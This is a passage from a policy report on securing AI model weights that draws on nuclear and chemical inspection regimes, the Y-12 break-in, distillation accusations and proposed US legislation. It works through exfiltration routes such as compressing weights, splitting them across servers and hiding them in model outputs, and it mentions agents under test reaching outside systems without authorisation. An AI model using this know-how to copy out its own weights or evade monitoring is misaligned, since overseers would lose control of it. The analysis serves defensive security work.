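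The NRC could instead have staffed its own team by recruiting 40 people with special operations or security experience. The Energy Department had also offered to supply attackers, probably through a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no nuclear power plants. NRC staff left this offer out of the options they gave the commissioners, and the inspector general concluded that they should have included it. Industry representatives worried that a permanent team would become too skilled and exceed the design basis threat, but a stronger team would also have made the tests more convincing.

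Two teams now carry out the attacks, one managed by the institute and the other by the reactor owners Entergy and NextEra. Operators can also propose their own teams for NRC approval. Because the industry manages the attackers, the test's independence depends heavily on the NRC writing the scenarios and supervising the teams.

### The changes approved in 2026

The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC in July 2025 to stop running the exercises and let operators run them. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the agency's staff instead proposed two NRC-run exercises per inspection, with operators allowed to write the scenarios. The NRC would choose the targets, the directions of attack and the features of the design basis threat to test, and would approve the finished scenarios.

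In April 2026 the commissioners approved the larger role for operators but kept to one NRC-run exercise, along with inspection of one run by the operator. They also went further than their staff had proposed by deciding that, after the current cycle ends in 2028, NRC inspectors will watch a single exercise run by the operator. The staff must give the commissioners a transition plan by June 2028, including how to manage without the mock attackers and laser equipment provided through the NRC's programme.

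The agency will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, and losing one will no longer count as a formal finding. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said the scenarios would be more realistic because operators know their plants better than the NRC does, and that without labels both sides would think about learning instead of winning.

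This reasoning has some merit, since a plant that fears a bad grade has a reason to dispute the rules. But the labels also gave Congress and the public a count of failures, and NRC staff acknowledged that the annual report would have to change without them. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if security performance declined, but a decline will be harder to notice when nobody records who won each mock attack.

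NRC staff also planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would limit how many features of the design basis threat one scenario could combine. They would stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unattended openings, and rely on other inspections to look for such routes. The staff admitted that this could look like testing less than the full threat.

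Lyman called the move to operator-run exercises "legally dubious". The 2005 law requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises, and to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the results. The NRC could argue that watching an exercise counts as conducting an evaluation. Critics could reply that an operator that designs its own test has the kind of conflict Congress wanted to limit.

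Routine inspections are shrinking too, from 287 hours a year at each reactor site to between 149 and 170 under the staff's proposal. Resident inspectors, whom the NRC stations at reactors to observe daily operations, took on a new yearly review of at least 16 hours, covering security staffing, equipment and unresolved faults. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices have at least 64 hours to examine a sample of subjects in more depth.

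Lyman argues that resident inspectors are already overworked and lack specialised security training. The staff paper had said that they would need a little training for the new task, but NRC's *Change Notice 26-024* (2026), which introduced the procedure in June, stated that no special training was required. Residents have one advantage over specialists, because they see the plant on ordinary days, when nobody has prepared for a visit.

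### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for the US nuclear weapons programme. Contractors ran it for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure in the country. Early on 28 July that year, three trespassers cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the uranium.

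The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures at almost every stage of the response. Alarms sounded, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One guard silenced an alarm without checking outside. Another pointed a movable camera at the area but missed the intruders, although they appeared in the picture. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to arrive said he noticed the trespassers only when they came up to his vehicle to surrender.

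A fixed camera covering the place where the intruders broke in had been out of service for about six months. Staff had also been checking only that each device sent a signal, not that all its functions worked. One function had failed that, if working, would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

Y-12 had nevertheless been getting high ratings. Federal officials based their quarterly reports on the contractors' self-assessments, and headquarters based its ratings on those reports. A separate federal review in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it examined only the alarm system, not whether anyone would respond properly to an alarm.

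Federal officials at the site received a daily list of faulty equipment, but neither they nor the contractors worked out what the faults meant together. Officials told investigators that they could not press for repairs as long as the contractor had a substitute measure in place, such as sending a guard to check an alarm. POGO's *Break-in Reveals Ineptitude at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds* reported the inspector general's warning that plans to reduce federal oversight of such sites needed careful thought.

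A month after the break-in, federal inspectors arrived to test the guards' knowledge. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy of it, with the answers, in a guard supervisor's vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how the copy got there. Inspectors had sent the draft test to the contractor for comment, partly because federal officials at such sites often lacked the knowledge to review it. Managers then passed it down to the officers who were due to take the test. The guards' employer denied any intent to cheat. The inspector general doubted the denial but had no direct evidence against it.

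Y-12 is only one site, but the CFATS inspections and the audits that Mitch and colleagues cited also found operators falling short of their own assurances. Y-12 shows the further risk of weaker oversight, in which officials receive reports but do not check them. High marks can then pass from the contractor to headquarters without anyone testing the defence.

### Checking an AI developer

Inspectors could use the same three questions for model weights. A document audit would compare a developer's security measures with the attacker the developer claims to stop. It would catch a plan that promises to defend against insiders but lets one engineer copy the whole model. The European Commission can already make this comparison with the reports it receives, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

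On a site visit, inspectors could check whether the developer follows its plan. They might choose storage devices at random and look for them in the register of copies, or compare the list of people who can access the weights with the list of current employees. Y-12 suggests that inspectors could also test how people respond to an alarm, as well as whether it is switched on. An inspector could ask an employee to copy a harmless marked file to an unapproved laptop, then time how long someone takes to respond.

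Nuclear inspections suggest that computer security deserves much of inspectors' attention. In 2025 the NRC's 26 cybersecurity inspections at power plants produced 41 findings, while all its other security checks at those plants produced 20. The cyber programme began only in 2022, and the NRC expects the number of cyber findings to fall as plants gain experience. It has decided to do these inspections every three years instead of every two, though its staff conceded that this could delay the discovery of problems that operators miss.

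Interviews can expose habits that leave no record. Y-12's guards told investigators that they often learned a device was broken only when they tried to use it, and that workers turned up at night without warning. Inspectors at an AI company could ask engineers in private what they do when the approved way of moving weights is too slow. The answers would be more useful if the inspectors promised not to identify the engineers.

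To find out whether the defence works, a regulator would need a penetration test, in which skilled testers try to break in with permission. Government testers may know more about the methods of foreign intelligence services. Private firms would be easier to find, but a firm that hopes for more work from the developer has a conflict of interest like Wackenhut's. The regulator could choose the testers and charge the developer for them.

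The EU Code already asks signatories to carry out mock attacks, which they arrange themselves. American reactors will have roughly the same arrangement after 2028, except that an official will have to watch. The Commission's checks on developers' security have so far consisted of written questions.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers, promised something closer to resident inspectors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies accept embedded outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

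Evaluators in the building every day could notice a neglected alert or a copy of the weights on someone's laptop, which a yearly visitor might miss. But a resident inspector works for an agency that can fine a plant or shut it down, whereas these evaluators rely on a voluntary promise. The federal officials at Y-12 also had regular access, but it did little good because they believed they could not insist on repairs. Embedded evaluators would protect weights only if their terms covered security as well as the behaviour of models, and if they could report an unrepaired fault to someone with the power to act.

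### How a cyber test differs from an assault

An armed assault is over quickly, so a plant and its inspectors can stage all of it in one night. Thieves may spend months copying a model, so a short test may cover only part of the theft.

The criminal group in the worked threat statement takes 90 days to copy a one-terabyte file. If the developer's monitoring has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing the copying each day, the chance of noticing it before the theft is complete is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or 99 percent. For testers who copy at the same speed for two weeks, the chance is only 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 percent. A good defence would therefore miss the testers about half the time, and a regulator would be wrong to treat a miss as failure.

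A longer test would solve the problem at fairly low cost. A program can copy a dummy file for 90 days with little supervision, whereas keeping mock attackers outside a reactor for three months would be impractical. The dummy file should be the same size as the real weights and sit behind the same defences. Testers could prove they had stolen it without touching the real weights.

Cyber tests need less warning than physical mock attacks because there is no risk of anyone being shot and the developer doesn't need a second set of defenders. A few senior managers could know about the test while the security team does not. But there is usually no replica of the company's network to attack, so a careless tester could interrupt a service that customers depend on. The rules of the test would have to put some systems off limits, even though real thieves could attack them.

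Testers also cannot easily match a state's stock of unknown software flaws. The regulator could instead give them the access that one of these flaws would provide, such as control of one engineer's computer, and see how far they get. This would test the inner layers of defence, which GAO found reactor exercises often did not reach. The results would go out of date faster than those from a test of fences and guard posts, because developers change their software far more often than plants change their physical defences.

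### Scarce inspectors, and inspectors as a way in

People who could do this work are hard to find, and regulators would be competing for them with the developers, which can pay more. The NRC has relied on outside contractors for its cyber inspections, and in 2026 its commissioners asked staff to find out what expertise they would need to bring the work in-house by 2029. Government officials at Y-12 lacked the expertise to review the test that leaked, so they had to ask the contractor to review its own examination.

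A regulator may not need a large staff. One with two inspectors at each of ten companies and a testing team of 20 would need 40 specialists, the same number the NRC would have had to recruit for its own team of mock attackers. A smaller regulator could inspect every developer's documents and reserve full penetration tests for the models that would do the most harm if stolen.

A foreign intelligence service might recruit or hack any inspector with access to a developer's systems, so adding inspectors conflicts with RAND's advice to let fewer people reach the weights. Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by never holding the weights or the keys to them. They could watch employees run the checks, use the developer's machines instead of their own, and test with dummy files. Embedded evaluators who need to run a model could use an interface that does not let them copy it.

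A list of unrepaired weaknesses would be even more useful to a thief than the security plan. The regulator could leave these lists at the developer's offices and keep only a record of what needs repair and by when.

Staff who know that penetration tests happen may dismiss a real intrusion as a test. Guards at Y-12 made a similar mistake when they took the intruders' hammering for maintenance. Developers can reduce this risk by telling security staff to treat every intrusion as real and by naming one manager who can confirm within minutes whether it is a test.

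## Where model weights differ from nuclear material and chemicals

Regulators could adapt inspections and mock attacks to a computer network. But the argument from precedent also assumes that weights resemble nuclear material and dangerous chemicals in relevant ways, and a file has properties that plutonium and chlorine lack. Some of these differences only change what a security plan should contain, while others limit what any plan can achieve.

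### Copying leaves the original in place

A nuclear plant can discover a theft by weighing the material that is left, but copying a file leaves the original in place. A developer can instead count how many times the weights are read. Suppose 500 servers each load the weights once a week. The storage system should then record 500 complete reads that week, and a 501st needs an explanation, much as an inventory difference does at a fuel plant. A thief who can edit the log could delete the extra entry, so the log should be kept on a system that the storage staff do not control. Even then, a thief who has taken over one of the 500 servers could copy the weights from its memory without causing an extra read.

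Developers can also mark each copy of the weights with a hidden pattern that would show where a stolen copy came from. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested such marks in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* and found them cheap and reasonably robust. They preferred marking to the two other defences they studied, making the weights harder to compress and making them harder to find. A mark helps only if investigators get hold of the stolen copy. They would if someone posted it online, but an intelligence service could run it in secret for years.

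A plan for weights therefore has to put more effort into prevention than a nuclear plan does. Its section on responding to a theft should assume that the copy cannot be recovered, and focus on fixing the weakness that allowed the theft, tracing the source and warning others.

### How long a theft takes

The size of model weights helps the defender, because the time needed to steal them is the file size divided by the speed at which data can leave. A one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to move over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 megabytes a second, the same file takes about 28 hours.

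As with a vault door, the delay is useful only if someone responds in time. Suppose monitoring software raises an alarm after two hours, staff take an hour to decide that it is real, and cutting the connection takes three more. Over the gigabit connection, the thief would have finished copying the file almost four hours before the cutoff. Under the cap, the thief would have 216 gigabytes, just over a fifth of the file, which is probably worth far less than the whole.

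This estimate is optimistic, because the thief can shrink the file first.

| Speed of outgoing data | Full terabyte | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 1.7 hours | 17 minutes |

With 16-fold compression, even the capped theft finishes before the first alarm. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model of 1.5 billion parameters this much, and it lost 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test. Companies don't normally compress models so heavily, because they need to run them efficiently. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training, which in this experiment took about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training.

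The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. It rests partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, rather than on tests of what the repaired models could do. Many developers also run their models already compressed two or four times. If the terabyte file is already a quarter of its original size, a thief who can compress the original 16 times can shrink the file only four times further. The theft would then take about seven hours, an hour longer than the response.

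Splitting the file weakens the estimate too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who takes over 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If the weights total a terabyte, each piece is 100 megabytes, and a cap of 10 megabytes a second on each server would delay the thief by ten seconds. So the cap has to cover everything leaving the building. Even then, if the model runs in 20 buildings with a cap on each, a thief who sends part of the file from every building needs 1.4 hours instead of 28.

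### Public work on limiting outgoing data

In 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even a thief deep inside its systems would struggle to copy out the weights before someone noticed. It also found the work useful for learning what data was leaving its systems and why.

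A cap has to let customers' answers out, so a thief can hide pieces of the weights in them and collect the pieces through fake accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate the time such a theft would take with a formula that is equivalent to this one:

days = file size ÷ (compression × accounts × data sent to each account a day × share of that data that can hide something)

Suppose a thief has 10,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, and can hide stolen data in a tenth of it. The thief could then take 30 megabytes a day. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 91 years, or nearly six years if the weights were compressed 16-fold. If each account also received a one-megabyte picture every day, stealing the compressed weights would take two months. A developer can therefore weaken its protection against theft by adding pictures or video to its service,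 even if its security plan doesn't change.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a hacked server can hide data in those choices. If the server has to draw its random numbers from a fixed starting value, a separate trusted computer can rerun the model and see whether it would have chosen the same words. The match is never perfect because of small differences between machines, so a thief could still hide a little data. With one 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited this hidden data to under 0.5 percent of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model sending out a terabyte a day, they calculate that this would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200.

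Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the SL5 Task Force's physical limit on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To keep outputs small, they suggest deleting the model's written reasoning before its answers cross the boundary, or sending out summaries of results.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, distinguishes limiting the amount of communication between chips from recording its content. The same distinction applies to preventing theft, where a cap doesn't require anyone to read customers' conversations, but rerunning their requests means handling them a second time.

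### Weights in other companies' buildings

A fuel plant can keep most of its plutonium in a vault and take out what it needs, but model weights earn money only while they are loaded on machines serving customers, and many of those machines belong to cloud companies. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, points out that weights change constantly during training, on tightly controlled systems, while the finished weights of a model in service sit for long periods on other companies' hardware. The paper lists three ways to reach them there: through another customer's software on the same machine, through other chips on the same network, and by tapping the wiring between a chip and the rest of the computer.

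The cloud company that hosts the weights may be a threat as well. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and interprets this to include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Nobody has shown that a cloud company tried to steal weights, and one that did would put a very large business at risk. But a policy that promises protection against corporate espionage has to cover the companies that host the weights or openly exclude them.

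One answer is hardware that hides the weights even from the machine's owner, but this protection is still incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, a recent generation of AI processors, depend on the computer's main processor for part of it, and that commercial suppliers' security claims exclude physical attacks. *CloakLM* adds another obstacle by scattering the weights through a chip's memory in shuffled order, so a thief who copies the memory still has to work out how the pieces fit together.

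Another approach is to keep weights in fewer places. The SL5 draft puts the systems that handle weights in sealed "enclaves", each inside a single facility and with no network connection to any other. Larger transfers travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this isolation may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Carrying weights on physical devices also creates a risk of theft in transport, as with nuclear material, although a thief would still need the encryption key.

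A chemical site's security plan covered one site, but a plan for model weights has to cover every host that holds a copy and specify which company is responsible for each measure there. An inspector would also need the right to enter the host's data centre, and a law that binds only the developer may not provide it.

### When an equal model is public

No company may lawfully make plutonium available to the public, but a developer may publish its model weights. The EU Code therefore exempts models weaker than one whose weights are already public.

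Models with published weights are now close behind the leading models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a guide to work in the field, most of the frontier Chinese models known to outsiders have open weights. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that a US government testing centre rated GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. Anthropic found that users could easily get round the model's safeguards.

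If the lag stays at seven months, a developer that prevents every theft gives the world about seven months to prepare before published models catch up. That time can be very useful when a model finds software flaws, because companies can use the model to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. The benefit is smaller for biological weapons, because producing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment usually takes longer than updating software. The average lag is also a poor guide to when published models will acquire a particular dangerous skill, which might happen much sooner or much later.

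The purpose of protection therefore changes from keeping something out of circulation to controlling when others get it. RAND argues that the decision to publish a model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access. If a law makes one developer guard a model against spies but lets another publish its equal, it controls timing only until someone chooses to publish. A security plan would therefore list the skills in which the model is ahead of public ones. The developer would check that list whenever a strong model came out to see which protections were still delaying access.

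### Learning a model from its answers

Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, has no nuclear equivalent. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of using distillation on a growing scale.

| Month | Accuser | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
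| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six companies had made distillation the "core" of their development strategy |
| September | OpenAI | More than 15,000 users took part in a campaign to extract hidden reasoning, with a central group linked to Moonshot |
| October | Anthropic | Seven laboratories had targeted Claude, and Alibaba alone made over 151 million exchanges between May and July |

The February claim comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the agencies' claim comes from CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported OpenAI's allegation, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* gave the number of users. The October figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar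 Claude en secreto* (2026).

Anthropic reported that it linked accounts to companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in Moonshot's case, matches with the public profiles of senior staff. It also reported that it caught MiniMax while the campaign was running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good reason to believe that mass querying happened, but outsiders cannot check the evidence because the accusers have not published their logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusations, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips.

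Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation, and TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington rejected such accusations. Other claims have weaker support. IBTimes UK reported that allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, rested largely on anonymous sources. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. So the scale of the querying is better established than what the companies gained from it.

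Even if rivals can get a model's skills this way, a developer still has reasons to spend heavily on guarding the weights. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries have typically performed significantly below the original. A developer can also interrupt distillation, but it can do nothing about weights that have already left its systems. Anthropic claims that new defences cut the extraction of data by 90 to 99 percent, but admits that it has not yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to beat them. CNN Chile reports that Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable 5's cyber skills, then switched to an older Claude model and another company's model because the safeguards spoiled its results.

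One company's restrictions may partly move the problem to another company. IBTimes UK cites reports that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser.

A cap on outgoing data does little to stop someone from copying a model through its answers. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens at four bytes each, the answers would total about 600 gigabytes over three months and look like ordinary business traffic. The chemical programme's rule on diversion is a better precedent because it required dealers to consider buyers who lie about their identity. A plan for weights could similarly cover customer checks and unusual patterns of use. This would be only a partial defence, since queries can sometimes recover pieces of the weights themselves. Researchers have extracted the exact final layer of a model this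 way. Nevo told AI Frontiers that engineers have decades of evidence that a cryptographic key can sign 100 million messages without leaking, but no comparable evidence for AI models.

### Stolen weights go out of date

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, but a stolen model may be ahead of its competitors for a year or less. Rinberg and colleagues argue that if a theft takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time the theft is complete. If a model stays ahead for a year and the theft takes 200 days, the thief gets about five months of advantage.

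The argument that model weights need less protection as they age works best for theft by competitors. A company that steals last year's model gains little commercially, but a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen only needs a model that is good enough. Old weights become less dangerous when defences improve or published models catch up, and the release of a better closed model doesn't guarantee either. A developer should therefore not relax protection merely because it has stopped selling a model. Unlike owners of plutonium, it can delete copies it no longer needs, which would be cheaper than guarding them.

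A thief also needs computing power to use stolen weights, whereas a thief of plutonium needs a bomb design and a workshop. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, $1,000 would buy 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, although the thief would need access to machines large enough to hold the model. That is ample for a small group seeking advice but far too little for a state that wants thousands of copies doing research around the clock. For such a state, the supply of chips may matter as much as the weights. Just Security attributes part of the American lead in AI to computing power. Controls on chips can therefore limit what some thieves gain from stolen weights, but they do little to stop a thief who needs only a few good answers.

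### A model as an insider

A security plan for weights has to consider that the model, unlike plutonium, may itself break the rules. In 2026, agents under test at leading developers reached outside systems without authorisation. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models a "distinct form of insider threat". They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at it. The answer-checking method of Rinberg and colleagues catches a hacked server that changes the model's output, but not a model whose normal behaviour is to reveal its own weights.

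Some precautions that nuclear facilities take against their own employees work poorly on an AI model. A developer cannot interview a model's former colleagues or threaten the model with prison. Requiring two approvals for each access gives little protection if both approvers are copies of one model, because whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead the other. In other respects a model is easier to supervise than a person. The developer can record everything the model does, test it thousands of times before trusting it, and withdraw its permissions in seconds.

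The security plan should therefore list the model as a user of the system, with its own limits and no ability to read its weights. The SL5 draft moves toward this by having models run experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

### Insiders, few sites and graded harm

The nuclear approach to employees transfers well to model weights, partly because intelligence agencies already use a similar approach to protect files. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, took classified documents from the NSA, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits, according to AI Frontiers. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights.

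Few companies hold frontier weights, just as few hold weapon-usable nuclear material. But those companies may store the weights in dozens of data centres, so a regulator's workload depends on how many hosts they use. Limiting the number of hosts would make inspection easier and close off some of the routes by which a thief could split up the file.

Graded protection carries over to people as well as models. The SL5 draft has five levels of vetting, from basic checks to verified interviews with the employee and their references.

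## Proposals for mandatory weight security and the case against them

No AI law in force requires developers to get their weight security approved and then admit inspectors. Mitch and colleagues designed a law that would require both, as well as three lighter alternatives. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would impose some of these requirements.

### What RAND's study can support

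The researchers reviewed the literature, studied existing security regimes and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They count seven regimes, but their methods chapter lists eight: the nuclear and chemical rules, two sets of rules for government contractors, and the rules for power grids, health records, payment cards and cloud services sold to federal agencies. A later table leaves out the cloud programme, which probably explains the count of seven.

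All the regimes had four elements to some extent, and those with a weak element tended to have more gaps in security.

| Element | What it means | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Legal power, staff and expertise | The office that enforces health-record rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while data breaches rose |
| Security requirements | A clear standard for companies to meet | The power industry's own cybersecurity standards left out some recognised good practice |
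| Verification | Checks that companies keep their promises | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so payment-card firms with serious weaknesses got certificates |
| Enforcement | Fines, lost privileges or bad publicity | Before 2005 the power industry's standards body could not compel its members, and some did not fully comply |

Mitch and colleagues acknowledge limits in this evidence. Some government experts were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking office, and few interviewees worked for an AI developer at the time. The regimes are nearly all American. Most importantly, the researchers could not tell which regimes work best because there is so little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. Their study is therefore good evidence of how regimes fail, but weak evidence that a well-built one prevents theft.

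### The mandatory model

Under the researchers' strictest option, SAFE-AI, Congress would pass a law to prevent the theft, misuse and compromise of high-risk general-purpose models. The law would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates models by voluntary agreement, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the main decisions.

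Developers would report their training runs through a secure website, and the regulator would use the amount of computing to assign a tier.

| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10^26 | A security plan that addresses attacks by states, regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 | A security plan that meets baseline standards, and yearly audits |
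| 3 | Less than 10^23 | Registration, baseline standards and self-certification |

The baseline standards would prescribe specific controls, which the researchers suggest setting at about SL3. Tier 1 developers would also have to meet performance standards at about SL3 to SL4. For example, one standard would require them to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights, but developers could choose how to do so.

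A Tier 1 developer would first look for weaknesses in its systems, staffing and suppliers, then write a security plan. The regulator would review and approve the plan and inspect the developer. The developer would then submit regular network scans and a quarterly report covering minor incidents and how quickly it detects and responds to intrusions. It would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as someone copying data out. Testers from the NSA or CISA would try to break in, and employees could report violations confidentially.

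If the developer failed an audit, the regulator would set deadlines for repairs, such as 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones, and would fine the developer only if it missed them. The researchers suggest fines of $100,000 to $500,000 for lapses such as late reports, up to $10 million for repeatedly neglecting core controls, and at least $10 million for systemic failures, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixed them. They would cap the total at a share of annual revenue, for example 2 percent. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after a $10 million fine and 78 days of daily fines. The regulator could also name the developer publicly or halt its training and deployment, which would probably worry a company racing its competitors more than the fines.

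Most of these steps follow CFATS. Registration corresponds to the Top-Screen, and the tiers, vulnerability assessment, approved plan, inspection and chance to fix problems before a fine all have counterparts in the chemical programme. The government-run penetration tests are closer to the NRC's mock attacks, and the board resembles the NRC's five commissioners.

SAFE-AI lacks two important parts of the nuclear regime. A nuclear plant needs a licence before it may hold Category I material, but Mitch and colleagues do not make approval a condition of training a model. A developer could have finished weights on its servers before the regulator had finished reviewing its plan. They also provide no official design basis threat. Without one, a developer and its testers could disagree about whether a "sophisticated" state attacker has a hundred people or a thousand.

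### The three lighter options

The first alternative uses the government's buying power. The federal programme that approves cloud services would also approve AI developers whose models federal agencies use. Each developer would hire an accredited assessor and write a security plan, and could lose its approval if it did not fix problems.

Under the second alternative, an industry consortium would write standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its rulings. Under the third, the government would help developers with technical standards, threat intelligence, penetration tests and staff vetting, but there would be no common rules.

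| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and SAFE-AI's top mark for security looks doubtful. Its standards stop at about SL4, while the voluntary federal-use option would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. SAFE-AI's advantage is that a developer cannot avoid it by turning down government work.

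The power industry's history suggests that voluntary certification is hard to enforce. Its standards body ran a voluntary scheme for years, then asked Congress for authority to penalise companies that ignored it. An AI consortium would have the same problem, and expelling a member would not make that member's weights any safer.

Voluntary cooperation would help under any of the other options. CISA's testers once spent nearly 200 days attacking a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. The longer test suits model weights better because a thief may take months to copy them.

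### Bills in Congress

The most developed bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers cybersecurity for "nonpublic model weights" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). "Nonpublic" is clearer than California's "unreleased" because it plainly includes closed models that customers already use. Unauthorised access to weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

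The bill also has stricter compliance checks than California's law. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and an outside auditor would check compliance every year. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. But no official would approve a developer's framework in advance, and private firms would do the inspections.

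Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with weaker security than a less useful one. A verifier could still insist on strong protection for both, but the developer would have a legal argument against it. The NRC, by contrast, is not allowed to consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires.

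Other proposals deal with parts of the problem. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026 that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to explain how they secure nonpublic weights, ArcaMax reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) counts thefts of weights, and attempted thefts with a "credible prospect" of success, as incidents. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner, deals with tracking AI security and safety incidents. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill that would direct GAO to audit the measures protecting weights.

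A mandatory testing programme proposed in Congress could make weights easier to steal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to give the Energy Department their weights on request. The government would then hold copies of the most valuable models in one place, as CISA did with chemical plants' security plans. Testers could avoid collecting the weights by working on the developer's own machines.

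Industry has mostly asked for uniform national rules and government help. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework and presented developers' voluntary commitments, CAISI's evaluations and the state laws as existing building blocks. The blueprint appeared the day after a White House order on AI security, in the week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In 2025, Anthropic asked the government for security standards and closer contact with the intelligence agencies, a request nearer to RAND's cooperative option than to SAFE-AI.

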